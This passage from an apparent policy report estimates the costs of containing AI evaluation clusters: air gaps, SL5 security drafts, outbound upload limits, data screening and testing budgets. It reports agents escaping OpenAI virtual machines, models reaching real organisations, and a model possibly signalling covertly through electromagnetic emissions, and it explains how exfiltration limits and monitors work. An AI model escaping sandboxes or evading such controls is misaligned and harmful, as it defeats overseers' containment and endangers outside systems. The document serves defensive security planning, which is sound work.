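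The buildings follow the same standard as the rooms for classified intelligence whose costs are given earlier in this report. The racks in the inner zones also have their own shielding, which must reduce signal power by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion. One reason for this requirement is that an advanced model might learn to communicate covertly with a nearby receiver by varying its machines' electromagnetic emissions.

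Only staff with the highest of five vetting levels can enter the secure areas without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. Escorting outsiders costs little in wages. If a cluster the size of Venado needed one two-hour repair a day by an outside technician, two escorts at $150 an hour each would cost about $220,000 a year, compared with $67 million for the accelerators.

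The draft does not yet include measures specific to misaligned AI. It treats a misaligned model as a kind of insider and relies on the overlap with defences against states. The air gap helps against both, since it keeps an escaped agent off the public internet. But the draft allows agents to be confined in virtual machines, and OpenAI's agents escaped from some virtual machines in 2026, so the test machines would still need their own boundary, as they would on a closed government network.

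### What new tests would have to wait for

All data from outside goes first to a physically separate staging area. Automated detectors scan it for content designed to attack AI systems, such as poisoned training data and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules. Anything a detector flags or can't process goes into quarantine for human review. The draft explicitly applies this screening to evaluation data, as well as to prompts, code and configuration files.

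This complicates safety testing because many tests deliberately contain such content. A test of whether an agent obeys malicious instructions on a web page has to include those instructions, and a hacking exercise may include working attack code. A good detector would therefore flag many of the most important tests. If it flagged 300 of 1,000 new tasks and each took half an hour to review, the review would cost $22,500 at $150 an hour and take 150 hours, or almost two weeks for two full-time reviewers.

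A stored copy of the web would be much more expensive to screen. If detectors flagged one page in a thousand from a collection of a billion, people would have to review a million pages. At a minute each, that would take about 16,700 hours and cost $2.5 million. The draft lets an organisation review only a sample of the quarantined material, and testers could discard the other flagged pages, though this would leave more gaps in the collection.

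Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best detectors available for screening data are not good enough against sophisticated adversaries. They want operators to record which detector version checked each piece of data, so that the data can be rescanned when detection improves significantly.

Testers could avoid much of the wait by writing new tasks inside the air gap, since the staging rule applies to external data. This would suit the developer's own staff, but outside evaluators would have to work at the site, under escort or after extensive vetting.

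New checkpoints could reach the tests faster than at the classified-style site considered earlier. If a developer trains and tests a model in the same inner zone, a checkpoint never has to cross the outer boundary, avoiding the estimated 13-hour transfer. A separate test site would still need a drive for every checkpoint. However, tests that share a zone with training compete with it for accelerators.

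The rules for code are strictest in the inner zones, where software can run only after it has been tested, approved and cryptographically signed. The draft bans interactive coding, in which a researcher runs a few lines of code, looks at the result and immediately changes the code. Most software for agentic evaluations needs only the model's replies and can stay outside the inner zones, so this rule affects it very little.

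Interpretability research, which examines a model's internal activity, would be delayed much more because its tools have to run in the inner zone with the weights. An experiment that needs 30 revisions of the code might take two days interactively, but six weeks if testing and signing took one working day per revision. Researchers could reduce the delay by getting approval for a flexible tool and changing only its settings. They could also develop their methods on a less sensitive model outside the inner zone, although a new model may behave in ways that require new code.

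### Limiting what leaves the inner zone

Model weights are much larger than most secrets, so a slow outgoing connection can protect them even after other defences fail. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* set out this idea in 2024. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that an intruder who controls the computers can't raise it. They have not yet chosen a figure.

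The difficulty is that the agents' output has to use the same connection. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and each token takes 4 bytes. If the agents produce a million tokens a second, they need a connection of 4 megabytes per second, and a thief who filled that connection could copy out the model in

2,000,000 MB / 4 MB per second = 500,000 seconds, or about 5.8 days

An assumed limit of 100 kilobytes per second would extend the time needed to copy out 2 terabytes to about 231 days. But the agents could then produce only 25,000 tokens a second, or 2.16 billion a day, enough for 2,160 runs with a million output tokens each.

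Changing the limit can't remove this conflict. If *M* is the size of the model in bytes, *L* the limit in bytes per second and *b* the number of bytes per token, stealing the model takes *M*/*L* seconds and the agents can produce *L*/*b* tokens per second. The agents can therefore produce *M*/*b* tokens in the time a theft takes, whatever the limit. In this example, that is 500 billion tokens, or 500,000 runs. A stricter limit gives staff more time to notice a theft, but the 500,000 runs also take longer.

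For most capability tests, 2,160 runs a day is plenty. That rate would allow six full passes of the 71 hacking exercises. The 30,000 runs needed to rule out a behavior that occurs more than once in 10,000 runs would take two weeks, so a developer could not repeat that test weekly.

However, a million output tokens is a lot for one run. Input tokens enter the inner zone instead of leaving it, and Artificial Analysis's tests of GPT-6 Astra used about 31 input tokens for every output token. At that ratio, a $20 run of 5.5 million tokens would produce only about 170,000 output tokens. The same connection could carry the output of about 12,600 such runs a day, so 30,000 runs would take less than two and a half days.

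Research agents may need the connection too. If they used 90% of it, only 216 of the larger runs would fit in a day, too few for one full pass of the hacking exercises. A developer could avoid this by giving tests their own inner zone with its own outgoing connection.

Copying the uncompressed weights in 231 days would also require a thief to fill the connection constantly, which would block all other work and be easy to notice. Using a tenth of the connection, the thief would need more than six years. In *text compression can be used to help secure model weights*, a post about their research, Rinberg and co-authors say that outbound limits give defenders more time to detect and respond to a theft. They estimate that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about the same size, so a limit loose enough for that traffic would delay a thief by only about a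 day. A test cluster has no customers, so its limit can be far lower.

A slow connection is also easier to inspect. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that ordinary monitoring methods may not keep up with the data rates in AI systems. At 100 kilobytes per second, the outgoing connection carries at most 8.6 gigabytes a day, which an ordinary server could scan in full.

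Limits on outbound data do little to contain agents, and they are just as poor at protecting small secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some valuable research ideas can leak in a brief conversation.

### How compression changes the limit

Operators can fit more runs through the same connection by sending less text per run. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's reasoning before its replies leave the inner zone. Any monitor that reads the reasoning would then have to run inside that zone, as approved software. Researchers who wanted to read it would need the transcripts copied to a drive, and staff would have to check that the drive didn't contain model weights.

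Compression can save much more. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) run the same small language model on both sides of a connection. The model predicts each next token, and the sender uses fewer bits for likely tokens than for unlikely ones. The receiver makes the same predictions, so it can reconstruct the text exactly.

In their test on chatbot conversations about code, compression reduced the text to 28% of its original size with a general model and 10% with one adapted to the subject. The original size is the length of the token numbers, which is about 15 bits per token for the model they used, less than half of 4 bytes (32 bits). The table's figures depend on agents' commands compressing as well as these conversations.

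| Form of the output | Bits per token | Tokens per second at 100 kB/s | Runs per day with 1 million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 32 | 25,000 | 2,160 |
| Token numbers | 15 | 53,000 | 4,600 |
| Compressed with a general model | 4.2 | 190,000 | 16,500 |
| Compressed with an adapted model | 1.5 | 530,000 | 46,000 |

A developer could instead keep the original 2,160 runs a day and lower the limit to less than 5 kilobytes per second. Copying out the uncompressed weights would then take more than 13 years. But attackers can compress the weights too. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) report in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that weights can shrink at least 16-fold, which would offset most of the gain from compressing the text.

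This kind of compression requires extra computation on both sides. Small numerical differences between machines can also make the two copies of the model produce different outputs, which may leave the rest of the message unreadable. In an agentic evaluation, a corrupted command could ruin a run and make the model being tested look less capable than it is.

Rinberg and colleagues also tried a much more extreme method. A weaker model outside the protected area attempts a problem, then asks a stronger model ten yes-or-no questions, so only ten bits have to leave the area. The weaker model corrected between 23% and 72% of its failures on easier benchmarks and between 7% and 38% on harder ones. This may be useful for getting work done, but it would be a poor test of the stronger model because the score would measure what the weaker model can do with hints. On the easier benchmarks, the weaker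 model did almost as well when it answered its own questions.

### Cost statements and the inference-only pilot

Nevo wrote the SL5 proposal for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. The proposal is for full-scale, government-owned facilities run in partnership with companies. Nevo writes that they would need "tens of billions in funding", but does not give their computing capacity or break down the cost.

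Much of that sum could be the ordinary price of a very large data centre. Amazon's planned spending on government AI computing comes to about $38,500 per kilowatt, and at that rate $30 billion would buy about 780 megawatts without SL5 protections. The statement therefore can't be used to estimate how much isolation adds to the cost.

Nevo recommends starting with small pilot sites that run inference but not pretraining, the most computing-intensive stage of training. The pilots would test security technology, train staff and handle sensitive government work. They could also provide emergency protection for a model whose importance becomes clear only after training. Nevo doesn't estimate what the pilots would cost.

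In 2025, Thiergart called it an open question whether inference could continue at SL5 at all. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that proven technology is enough to build SL5 inference sites today. The design uses data diodes, strictly separated systems and formal methods (mathematical techniques for proving that a component behaves as specified). RAND suggests such sites for pilots, national security and emergency response, because limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted access make them unsuitable for general use.

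A pilot of this kind is a better template for a test cluster than a full-scale facility is. Testing uses a model that already exists, so the cluster needs only enough accelerators to run copies of it, not the huge connected system used for pretraining. A developer can start with a few copies and add more as testing grows. As in the earlier examples, the number of reserved accelerators would largely determine the cost.

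An inference site would still need changes before it could test agents. The design in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) has intermittent service, fixed software, no networking and few people on site. Intermittent service is acceptable for starting tests and collecting results, but not for the steps within a run. If each step of a 100-step run waited one minute at a gate, the run would take an extra 100 minutes. If the gate opened once a day, the run would take more than three months. The part of the system that runs the agent's tools therefore has to be inside the facility, connected directly to the model.

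Fixed software is also hard to combine with continuous evaluation, which constantly needs new tasks and tools. One compromise would be to freeze the software that runs the model, bring in new weights as data, and allow frequent changes only on the tool machines. This becomes harder as the site supports more kinds of test. Comer and Young found limited benefit in adding controls to a general-purpose data centre, and favour a system built for one purpose.

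### Whether to build early

The task force wants SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029, with laboratories able to activate it within six months of deciding to. Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives a range of three to six months for activation. It also predicts that, without a change of course, automated AI research will probably arrive before SL5. According to MATS, a research training programme, the SL5 team is already prototyping mock data centres with frontier laboratories.

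The main argument for starting now is that some parts, such as the missing chip protections, take years to design and build. Walls are also easier to shield during construction. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that building in security from the start is simpler and more cost-effective than adding it later, and is sometimes the only option.

Early preparation can be worth paying for even though SL5 may not be necessary. If preparing a building costs *a* now and converting it later would cost *b*, preparation saves money on average when the probability of needing SL5 is greater than *a*/*b*. With assumed costs of $50 million now and $300 million later, the threshold is one in six. The threshold would be lower if conversion also left expensive accelerators idle.

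Companies may still decline to pay for this security. Nevo argues that much of the harm from a stolen or sabotaged model would fall on people outside the company, and that a company spending heavily on security could lose ground to competitors that don't. Nevo therefore wants the government to lead and fund much of the work. Nevo also expects that developing the tools before anyone has to use them would cause little slowdown.

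Operating at SL5 would cost more than being ready for it. Thiergart warned that dividing information as strictly as most government insider programmes do would make AI companies prohibitively unproductive, and that leading engineers would not want to move to a remote desert site. The draft allows offices in cities, but people would have to work there without wireless devices or video calls. If these restrictions made 200 researchers, each costing $500,000 a year, 10% less productive, the loss would be $10 million a year, about 45 times the assumed cost of escorting repair technicians.

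Vetting staff is another serious difficulty. Thiergart considers US government clearances too slow for the industry, which also employs many non-US citizens. The draft's alternative is a private system with a detailed disclosure form, interviews for the most sensitive posts, and new checks every 13 to 18 months. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this would be enough against a determined state, and say privacy laws in California and Illinois may restrict staff monitoring. They also question how much assurance a company gains when its own security chief certifies its buildings.

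A developer that needs only containment could leave out the most intensive vetting as well as the shielding. There may also be a cheaper standard for weights that are valuable but not yet a top target for states. NIST (2026) put a RAND standard for SL3 on the agenda of a July workshop, alongside the SL5 draft.

Even at SL5, vetting would be easier for a test cluster than for a whole laboratory. A developer might find 20 or 30 suitable operators among its existing staff, and most researchers could keep working outside the cluster. Isolating all frontier research in the same way would require vetting hundreds of people, including some who would be hard to replace if they failed the vetting.

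## What an isolated evaluation cluster costs and how much testing it allows

An air-gapped cluster with 1,000 accelerators running agents costs about $32 million to $64 million a year for accelerators, secure rooms, transfer gates and staff, compared with $26 million to $52 million for a segmented cluster of the same size. An air gap reduces testing by more than the higher cost alone would, because its accelerators will probably be idle more often. In an illustrative example, a developer with a budget of $50 million a year could complete 416 full passes on a segmented cluster, 187 behind an air gap, or 362 if only the most dangerous tenth of the tasks were air-gapped.

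### The cases compared

The table runs roughly from the loosest isolation to the strictest. "Est." marks a figure that depends on assumed prices or quantities.

| Case and degree of isolation | Hardware | Building | Staff | Transfer and updating | Delay | Testing frequency | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tests of Anthropic's models: sandbox linked only to the model | Servers for the tools | None | $6,200 per evaluation, with tokens for trial escapes (est.) | Files for each new task | Pause of up to 39 days | Whenever the developer grants access | No internet by default |
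| Gemini trials: secure enclave on a rented machine | A few percent more time for most large models | None | $96,000 for agreements and code review (est.) | Both sides approve the code | Four weeks of review (est.) | Two trials | Questions only, no tools |
| OpenAI's research clusters: segmented | About 20% more for monitoring | Little | Unpublished | A stored web to keep current | Pauses of 14 and 11 days | Throughout training | No live web |
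| UK AISI's Zero Energy range: segmented | $13–77 per run for servers (est.) | None | $600,000 for design (est.) | Tools installed in advance | Nine-week pause of related tests | 12 runs in about four days | One simulated network |
| US military ranges: separated by classification | $84,000 per event (est.) | Existing sites | $1 million per event (est.) | Wiping after each event | Two days per wipe (est.) | Separate events | Custom networks and real weapon systems |
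| Venado at Los Alamos: closed government network | $67 million a year (est.) | $1.4 million a year (est.) | People with clearances | Weights carried in by hand | Seven months from agreement to classified service | No agent tests reported | Scientific research |
| SL5 draft: air-gapped | Tens of billions for full-scale sites, building included | Included | Two vetted people present at all times | Screening of all outside data | Up to six months to activate | 2,160 long runs a day (est.) | No live services |

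Only OpenAI's clusters combine strict isolation with agentic evaluation throughout training, and they are segmented rather than air-gapped. Nobody has reported running continuous agent tests behind an air gap, so any estimate of how often a developer could run them must be calculated.

An isolated cluster would also cover only part of continuous evaluation. OpenAI's November account of its safeguards describes sandboxes as the main protection during research. Once staff start using a model, OpenAI relies more on alignment tests and close monitoring. Those tests have to include the internal systems staff use, which an air-gapped cluster can only simulate.

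### What an accelerator costs in late 2026

Nvidia sells its leading accelerators in racks of 72. Nvidia says its newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, also contains 36 CPUs. The previous generation is the GB300 NVL72.

Published prices for these racks vary widely. Tom's Hardware reports that the investment bank Morgan Stanley estimates a GB300 rack at about $4 million and a Vera Rubin rack at $7.8 million, about a quarter of which is for memory. For another article, a source told Tom's Hardware that a GB300 rack costs $6 million to $6.5 million and a Vera Rubin rack $5 million to $7 million. The source warned that many quotes leave out a proper warranty. Zafar reports in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* that Bernstein, another investment bank, expects Vera Rubin racks to reach that price.

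A GB300 rack costs about $5 million, plus several hundred thousand dollars for networking, according to *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?*, an analysis by the venture capital firm Wing. This is probably the best evidence on price because it uses recent purchase orders.

The next table converts the lowest estimate for a GB300 rack and the highest for a Vera Rubin rack into a yearly cost per accelerator.

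| Input | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack of 72 accelerators | $4 million | $9.1 million | Banks' estimates |
| Networking per rack | $0.3 million | $0.5 million | Assumed, guided by Wing |
| Useful life | 4 years | 4 years | Assumed |
| Power per rack | 140 kW | 200 kW | Low from Wing, high assumed |
| Hardware per accelerator per year | $14,900 | $33,300 | Calculated |
| Electricity per accelerator per year | $1,600 | $2,300 | Assumes 8 cents per kWh and 20% extra for cooling |
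| Ordinary building and repairs per accelerator per year | $3,500 | $4,500 | Assumed |
| Total per accelerator per year | about $20,000 | about $40,000 | Calculated |

The low total comes to $2.28 for every hour of the year, and the high total comes to $4.57. Neither includes interest. If the hardware were useful for only three years, the low total would rise by about $5,000, or 25%.

The hardware in the high estimate may still be better value. NVIDIA claims that Vera Rubin runs models at a tenth of the cost per token of Blackwell, the generation that includes the GB300. Even if the real improvement were only threefold, a Vera Rubin accelerator that cost twice as much would make each test cheaper.

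Electricity is a small part of the total, so turning off idle accelerators saves little, at most 8% of their cost in the low estimate. IFP, the think tank that published Nevo's SL5 proposal, put the capital cost of the older H100 at about $45,000, or $11,250 a year over four years. It put the power bill at only 5% of that yearly sum. This is why owners of AI data centres try to run them at close to full capacity.

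Rental prices are even less certain. In mid-October, an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in transactions but $3.53 in the median advertisement, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), so the $3 an hour assumed in earlier examples is reasonable for an H100. It is too low for newer chips. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, found that the median posted price for the newest group of GPUs rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. A test cluster's GPUs may cost more than that, because the group includes the RTX 5090, a gaming card.

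At the top of the range, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 an hour for a B200 and $10.85 for a B300 in late November. These are "implied" prices, and customers may have paid less. An index by the research firm SemiAnalysis listed the B200 at $3.68 in April. Some of the difference must come from how each source measures prices, but rents for the newest chips also seem to have risen sharply.

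Renting 1,000 accelerators for a year would cost about $24 million at the H100 transaction price, $48 million at Sarı's median and $95 million at the B300 price. Owning them would cost $20 million to $40 million. At the B300 price of $10.85 an hour, renting would be cheaper than owning a GB300 rack only if the tester needed the accelerators less than about 21% of the time. An air gap usually requires a developer to buy hardware or reserve it for a long period, which at these prices is a disadvantage only if the cluster is idle most of the time.

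### Clusters of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 accelerators

The table below lists estimated fixed costs for an air-gapped facility, based on the staff, gate and room prices from earlier examples. All staff numbers are assumptions.

| Yearly fixed cost | 100 accelerators | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers who maintain and test the boundary, at $500,000 each | $1 million (2 people) | $2 million (4) | $5 million (10) |
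| Transfer gate, staffed around the clock | $2.7 million | $2.7 million | $2.7 million |
| Operators on site around the clock | $2.6 million (2 posts) | $2.6 million (2) | $7.9 million (6) |
| Secure room, spread over four years | $0.3 million | $0.6 million | $6.5 million |
| Total | $6.6 million | $7.9 million | about $22 million |

A dedicated cluster with a gate needs the same engineers. Its estimate also includes $0.7 million a year for an office-hours gate, but no extra operators or secure room. A segmented cluster needs only the engineers.

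The next table adds these costs to the cost of the accelerators. Each cluster has 100, 1,000 or 10,000 accelerators running agents, plus another 20% for monitoring at every degree of isolation except the first. The high estimates use the more expensive accelerators and double the fixed costs, because the work could be much larger than assumed. The utilisation figures are also assumptions.

| Degree of isolation | Utilisation | 100 accelerators, per year | 1,000, per year | 10,000, per year | Cost per useful hour with 1,000 |
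|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container or virtual machine | 80% | $2–4 million | $20–40 million | $200–400 million | $2.90–5.70 |
| Segmented cluster | 80% | $3.4–6.8 million | $26–52 million | $245–490 million | $3.70–7.40 |
| Dedicated cluster with a transfer gate | 70% | $4.1–8.2 million | $27–53 million | $246–491 million | $4.40–8.70 |
| Air-gapped facility | 60% | $9–18 million | $32–64 million | $262–524 million | $6.10–12.20 |

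The smallest cluster would cost slightly more than this in practice, because it needs 120 accelerators, including those for monitoring, and a buyer of whole racks would have to pay for 144.

An air gap is proportionally much more expensive for small clusters. Compared with segmentation, it makes each useful hour about 3.5 times as expensive with 100 accelerators, 1.6 times with 1,000 and 1.4 times with 10,000. At the largest site, idle accelerators cost more than the staff, gate and room together. In the low estimate, the fall in utilisation from 80% to 60% means that $240 million of accelerators do a quarter less work. That loss is worth $60 million, while the fixed costs are $22 million.

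A dedicated cluster of 1,000 accelerators costs almost the same per year as a segmented one, but each useful hour costs 17% more because its utilisation is lower.

### How many passes a budget buys

A developer with a fixed budget can work out the amount of testing from

passes per year = (budget − fixed cost of isolation) / cost per pass

Isolation raises the fixed cost, which leaves less money for tests. It also raises the cost per pass, because monitoring uses extra computing and a less busy cluster spreads its cost over fewer tests:

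cost per pass = tasks × repeats × cost per run × (1 + monitoring) × (ordinary utilisation / isolated utilisation)

Suppose a developer has $50 million a year and a suite of 500 tasks, runs each task ten times and pays $20 per run. Without isolation or monitoring, one pass through the suite costs 500 × 10 × $20 = $100,000, so the budget covers 500 passes. On a segmented cluster where monitoring adds 20% to the cost, a pass costs $120,000 and the budget covers 416.

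If an air gap has a fixed cost of $20 million a year and reduces utilisation from 80% to 60%, a pass costs

$100,000 × 1.2 × 80/60 = $160,000

The remaining $30 million pays for 187 passes, 55% fewer than on the segmented cluster. The fixed cost alone would have cut the number to 250, and the lower utilisation alone would have cut it to 312.

| Input | Segmented | Air-gapped | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
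| Yearly budget | $50 million | $50 million | Assumed |
| Fixed cost of isolation | None | $20 million | Assumed |
| Tasks × repeats | 5,000 runs | 5,000 runs | Assumed |
| Cost per run | $20 | $20 | Assumed; about 5.5 million tokens at GPT-6 Astra's list price |
| Monitoring | 20% | 20% | OpenAI's estimate for its own clusters |
| Utilisation | 80% | 60% | Assumed |
| Cost per pass | $120,000 | $160,000 | Calculated |
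| Passes per year | 416 | 187 | Calculated |

A budget of $50 million would pay for a segmented cluster with roughly 1,000 to 2,000 accelerators running agents. At that size, the fixed costs of an air gap, as priced above, come to about $8 million. The example's figure of $20 million is therefore pessimistic, and allows for a separate building, spare hardware and mistakes. The example also assumes that segmentation has no fixed cost. Including $2 million for engineers would reduce the number of passes from 416 to 400.

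The next table shows how the number of air-gapped passes changes with the two least certain inputs.

| Yearly fixed cost | 80% utilisation | 70% | 60% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 million | 350 | 306 | 262 | 175 |
| $20 million | 250 | 218 | 187 | 125 |
| $30 million | 166 | 145 | 125 | 83 |

With a fixed cost of $8 million and utilisation of 80%, an air gap would reduce testing by 16% compared with segmentation. With a fixed cost of $30 million and utilisation of 40%, it would reduce testing by 80%. Most of that range is plausible, so a developer wanting a better estimate should first measure how steadily its evaluation teams use accelerators now. It could do that from its existing records.

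If monitoring added 55%, as in the earlier invented example of hacking tests, the segmented cluster would complete only 322 passes. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI won't bill customers for the overhead, so it must come out of the company's own budget, as in the formula.

At this budget, an air gap mainly weakens tests for rare behavior. Even the worst result in the table, 83 passes, is enough to test one checkpoint a week. If the developer spread its whole budget over 52 weekly checkpoints, it could run each task about 80 times per checkpoint on the segmented cluster and 36 times behind the air gap. By the rule of three, 40,000 clean runs on the segmented cluster would rule out a behavior that occurs more than about once in 13,000 runs of this suite, while 18,000 clean runs behind the air gap would rule out only one that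 occurs more than once in 6,000.

A developer with less money would have to test less often. With a budget of $25 million, the segmented cluster could still complete 208 passes a year, but the air-gapped one would have $5 million left after its fixed cost, enough for 31 passes. A budget of $20 million would cover the air-gapped cluster's fixed cost but leave nothing for testing.

### Air-gapping only the most dangerous tests

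A developer can isolate some tests more strictly than others. In August, OpenAI applied its strictest safeguards to work involving Astra and all other cyber-related work, and less strict ones elsewhere. Those safeguards did not include an air gap, but a developer could divide its tests in a similar way to decide which ones to run behind one.

Suppose the developer air-gaps 10% of the 500 tasks, at a fixed cost of $5 million, and runs the rest on a segmented cluster. A pass then costs

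0.9 × $120,000 + 0.1 × $160,000 = $124,000

The remaining $45 million pays for 362 passes, only 13% fewer than with segmentation alone. Both the division of tasks and the $5 million are assumptions. The fixed costs given above for the smallest cluster total $6.6 million. A developer could reduce them to about $4.6 million by staffing the gate only during office hours.

This result still holds if the small cluster is often idle. At 20% utilisation, its share of the cost of each pass would rise from $16,000 to $48,000, and the developer could still complete 288 passes. If the share of tasks that need an air gap rose to 30%, with the original utilisation and fixed cost, a pass would cost $132,000 and the budget would cover 340 passes.

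The developer could also run the two groups of tests at different rates. Running the 50 dangerous tasks once a week would cost about $832,000 a year on top of the $5 million. The rest of the money would pay for 408 passes of the other 450 tasks. This would suit a developer that tests several models or checkpoints a week but expects dangerous abilities to change more slowly.

Deciding which tests are dangerous is difficult. Hacking tests with safeguards off are an obvious choice, since they led to the best-known incidents of 2026. But an agent may also do something reckless during ordinary work, particularly if a task turns out to be impossible. If the developer wrongly put five of its 50 most dangerous tasks on the segmented cluster, that cluster would run them about 18,000 times in a year of 362 passes. Network rules and monitoring would still give those runs some protection.

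Sorting by model may be safer than sorting by task. A developer could run every tool-using test of its most capable unreleased model behind the air gap, and test its other models on the segmented cluster. The new model would stay behind the air gap at least until the developer had evidence of how it behaves. This would protect against dangerous behavior in tests that looked harmless, but it would also put much more work behind the air gap when results were most urgent.

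### Peaks before releases

The formula uses average utilisation, but evaluators often need the most accelerators in the weeks before a release. Suppose a developer releases six models a year and needs four times its usual testing capacity for two weeks before each. A cluster built for the peak would run at full capacity for 12 weeks and at a quarter of capacity for 40. Its utilisation would be

(12 × 100% + 40 × 25%) / 52 = 42%

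A cluster half that size would be 85% busy doing the same work over the year, but each set of release tests would take at least four weeks instead of two. The developer would have to delay the release or skip some tests.

On a segmented cluster, the developer can borrow accelerators from training for two weeks. It can also rent more, but availability and price depend on the market. The price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes how hard it is to rent a cluster. Prices may also rise when several companies release models at about the same time. The investor Tunguz observes that the gap in rental price between the B200 and the older H200 widened again after the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex in February and had reached $1.80 an hour, though the timing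 doesn't prove that the launch caused the change.

An air-gapped cluster can't add rented accelerators at short notice, because staff have to bring them inside the boundary and check them first. Staff might also have to wipe or destroy the accelerators' storage before returning them.

Sharing a cluster would reduce the waste if the developers' peaks fell in different weeks. Two developers with the demand described above would then need five units of capacity in total, compared with eight with separate clusters, and utilisation would rise to 68%. If their releases coincided, the shared cluster would also need eight units, and utilisation would be no higher than with separate clusters. The developers would also have to trust the site with their unreleased models.

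A single developer can get more use from its cluster by filling quiet weeks with tests that aren't urgent, such as searches for rare behavior, which can stop and restart without losing completed runs. If these tests raised utilisation from 42% to 70%, each useful hour would cost 40% less. The saving is real only if the developer wanted the extra runs, since pointless work would also raise utilisation.

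### Limits that the budget formula leaves out

A transfer gate can limit testing even when there is money for more. If moving a checkpoint takes 13 working hours and staff handle one at a time, a gate open only during office hours can admit 160 a year, so a developer could not use each of its 187 passes on a different checkpoint. A gate staffed around the clock could admit more than 670. Staff could also admit more by overlapping the steps, for instance copying one checkpoint while inspecting another.

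The gate affects repeated tests of the same checkpoint much less, because the weights are already inside. Ten passes on one checkpoint need only one transfer of the weights, although each new batch of test tasks still needs inspection. The total number of passes should therefore be the number the budget allows or the number of checkpoints the gate admits times the passes on each, whichever is lower.

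The protections for model weights matter less in this example. Confidential mode would usually add a few percent to the cost of a pass with a large model. The 187 air-gapped passes would average about 2,600 runs a day, and the outgoing connection assumed for the SL5 draft could carry about 12,600 runs of this size.

Some tests, such as opening an account with a real company, can't take place behind an air gap at any price. If 50 of the 500 tasks needed live services, an air-gapped pass of the remaining 450 would cost $144,000 instead of $160,000, and the number of passes would rise from 187 to 208. The developer would appear to be testing more even though it had stopped testing some abilities. It should therefore report the number of tasks in each pass along with the number of passes, and list the tasks it left out.

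In the mixed arrangement, the developer could keep those 50 tasks on the segmented cluster, with approved connections and close monitoring. For tasks that need live services and are also among the most dangerous, the developer has to accept either a less realistic test or a greater risk of harm.

### Whether segmentation and monitoring are enough

An air gap may not be worth its cost if segmentation and monitoring already prevent serious harm, and it also depends on people being careful. Cheaper measures could have prevented both the open connection in Anthropic's tests and the misconfiguration of OpenAI's name server, which gives this objection some support.

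The main evidence against the objection is that agents are quickly getting better at attacking such boundaries, including OpenAI's virtual machines. The problem extends beyond OpenAI and Anthropic. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes that Meta has also disclosed evaluations in which models accessed real organisations.

Supporters of an air gap can reply that one failure could cost more than segmentation saves. In the example, 187 passes cost about $22.5 million a year on a segmented cluster and $50 million behind an air gap, so the saving is $27.5 million. An air gap is worth that money if

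reduction in the yearly chance of a failure × cost of the failure > $27.5 million

If a failure led only to an 11-day pause, costing $79.2 million by the earlier upper estimate, an air gap would have to reduce the annual chance of failure by about 35 percentage points to pay for itself. If a failure cost $1 billion, a reduction of 2.75 percentage points would be enough.

The $1 billion figure has a precedent in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under AI laws. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI counts a risk as systemic if a model could foreseeably cause more than $1 billion in property damage or more than 50 deaths in a single incident. This threshold is for classifying risks and doesn't show that an escape from a test would probably cause that much damage. The reported damage from the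 2026 incidents was nowhere near that high.

Nobody can currently measure the reliability of segmentation precisely enough to settle the argument. A year's 187 passes contain 935,000 runs, so a yearly failure chance of 2.75% corresponds to about one failure in 34 million runs. To show with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than that, a developer would need roughly 100 million runs without a failure, which would cost $2 billion at $20 per run. Even then, a new model could find a route through the boundary that the tested models had missed. Deliberately attacking the boundary is a much better use of money, but it finds individual flaws and can't establish such a low failure rate.

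The reply is more convincing for a few dangerous tests than for the whole suite. The mixed arrangement would cost about $5.7 million a year more than segmentation for the same 187 passes. To use invented probabilities, suppose air-gapping every task would lower the annual chance of a $1 billion failure by three percentage points, and the most dangerous tenth of the tasks accounted for 80% of that reduction. Air-gapping only those tasks would prevent $24 million of expected harm a year for $5.7 million. Air-gapping the rest would prevent another $6 million but cost about $22 million more, so it would make sense only if ordinary tasks carried much more of the risk.

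If a company expected to bear only a tenth of a $1 billion loss, a full air gap would have to lower the yearly chance of failure by 27.5 percentage points to save the company money. To correct underinvestment in security, IFP proposes that the government offer AI companies faster access to energy in return for stronger protection. Its proposal concerns the theft of models, but a government could use the same bargain to get companies to pay for containment. It could, for instance, help a company with a new data centre on the condition that the company build an air-gapped site for the most dangerous tests. The $5 million a year for such a site would be a small part of the data centre's cost.
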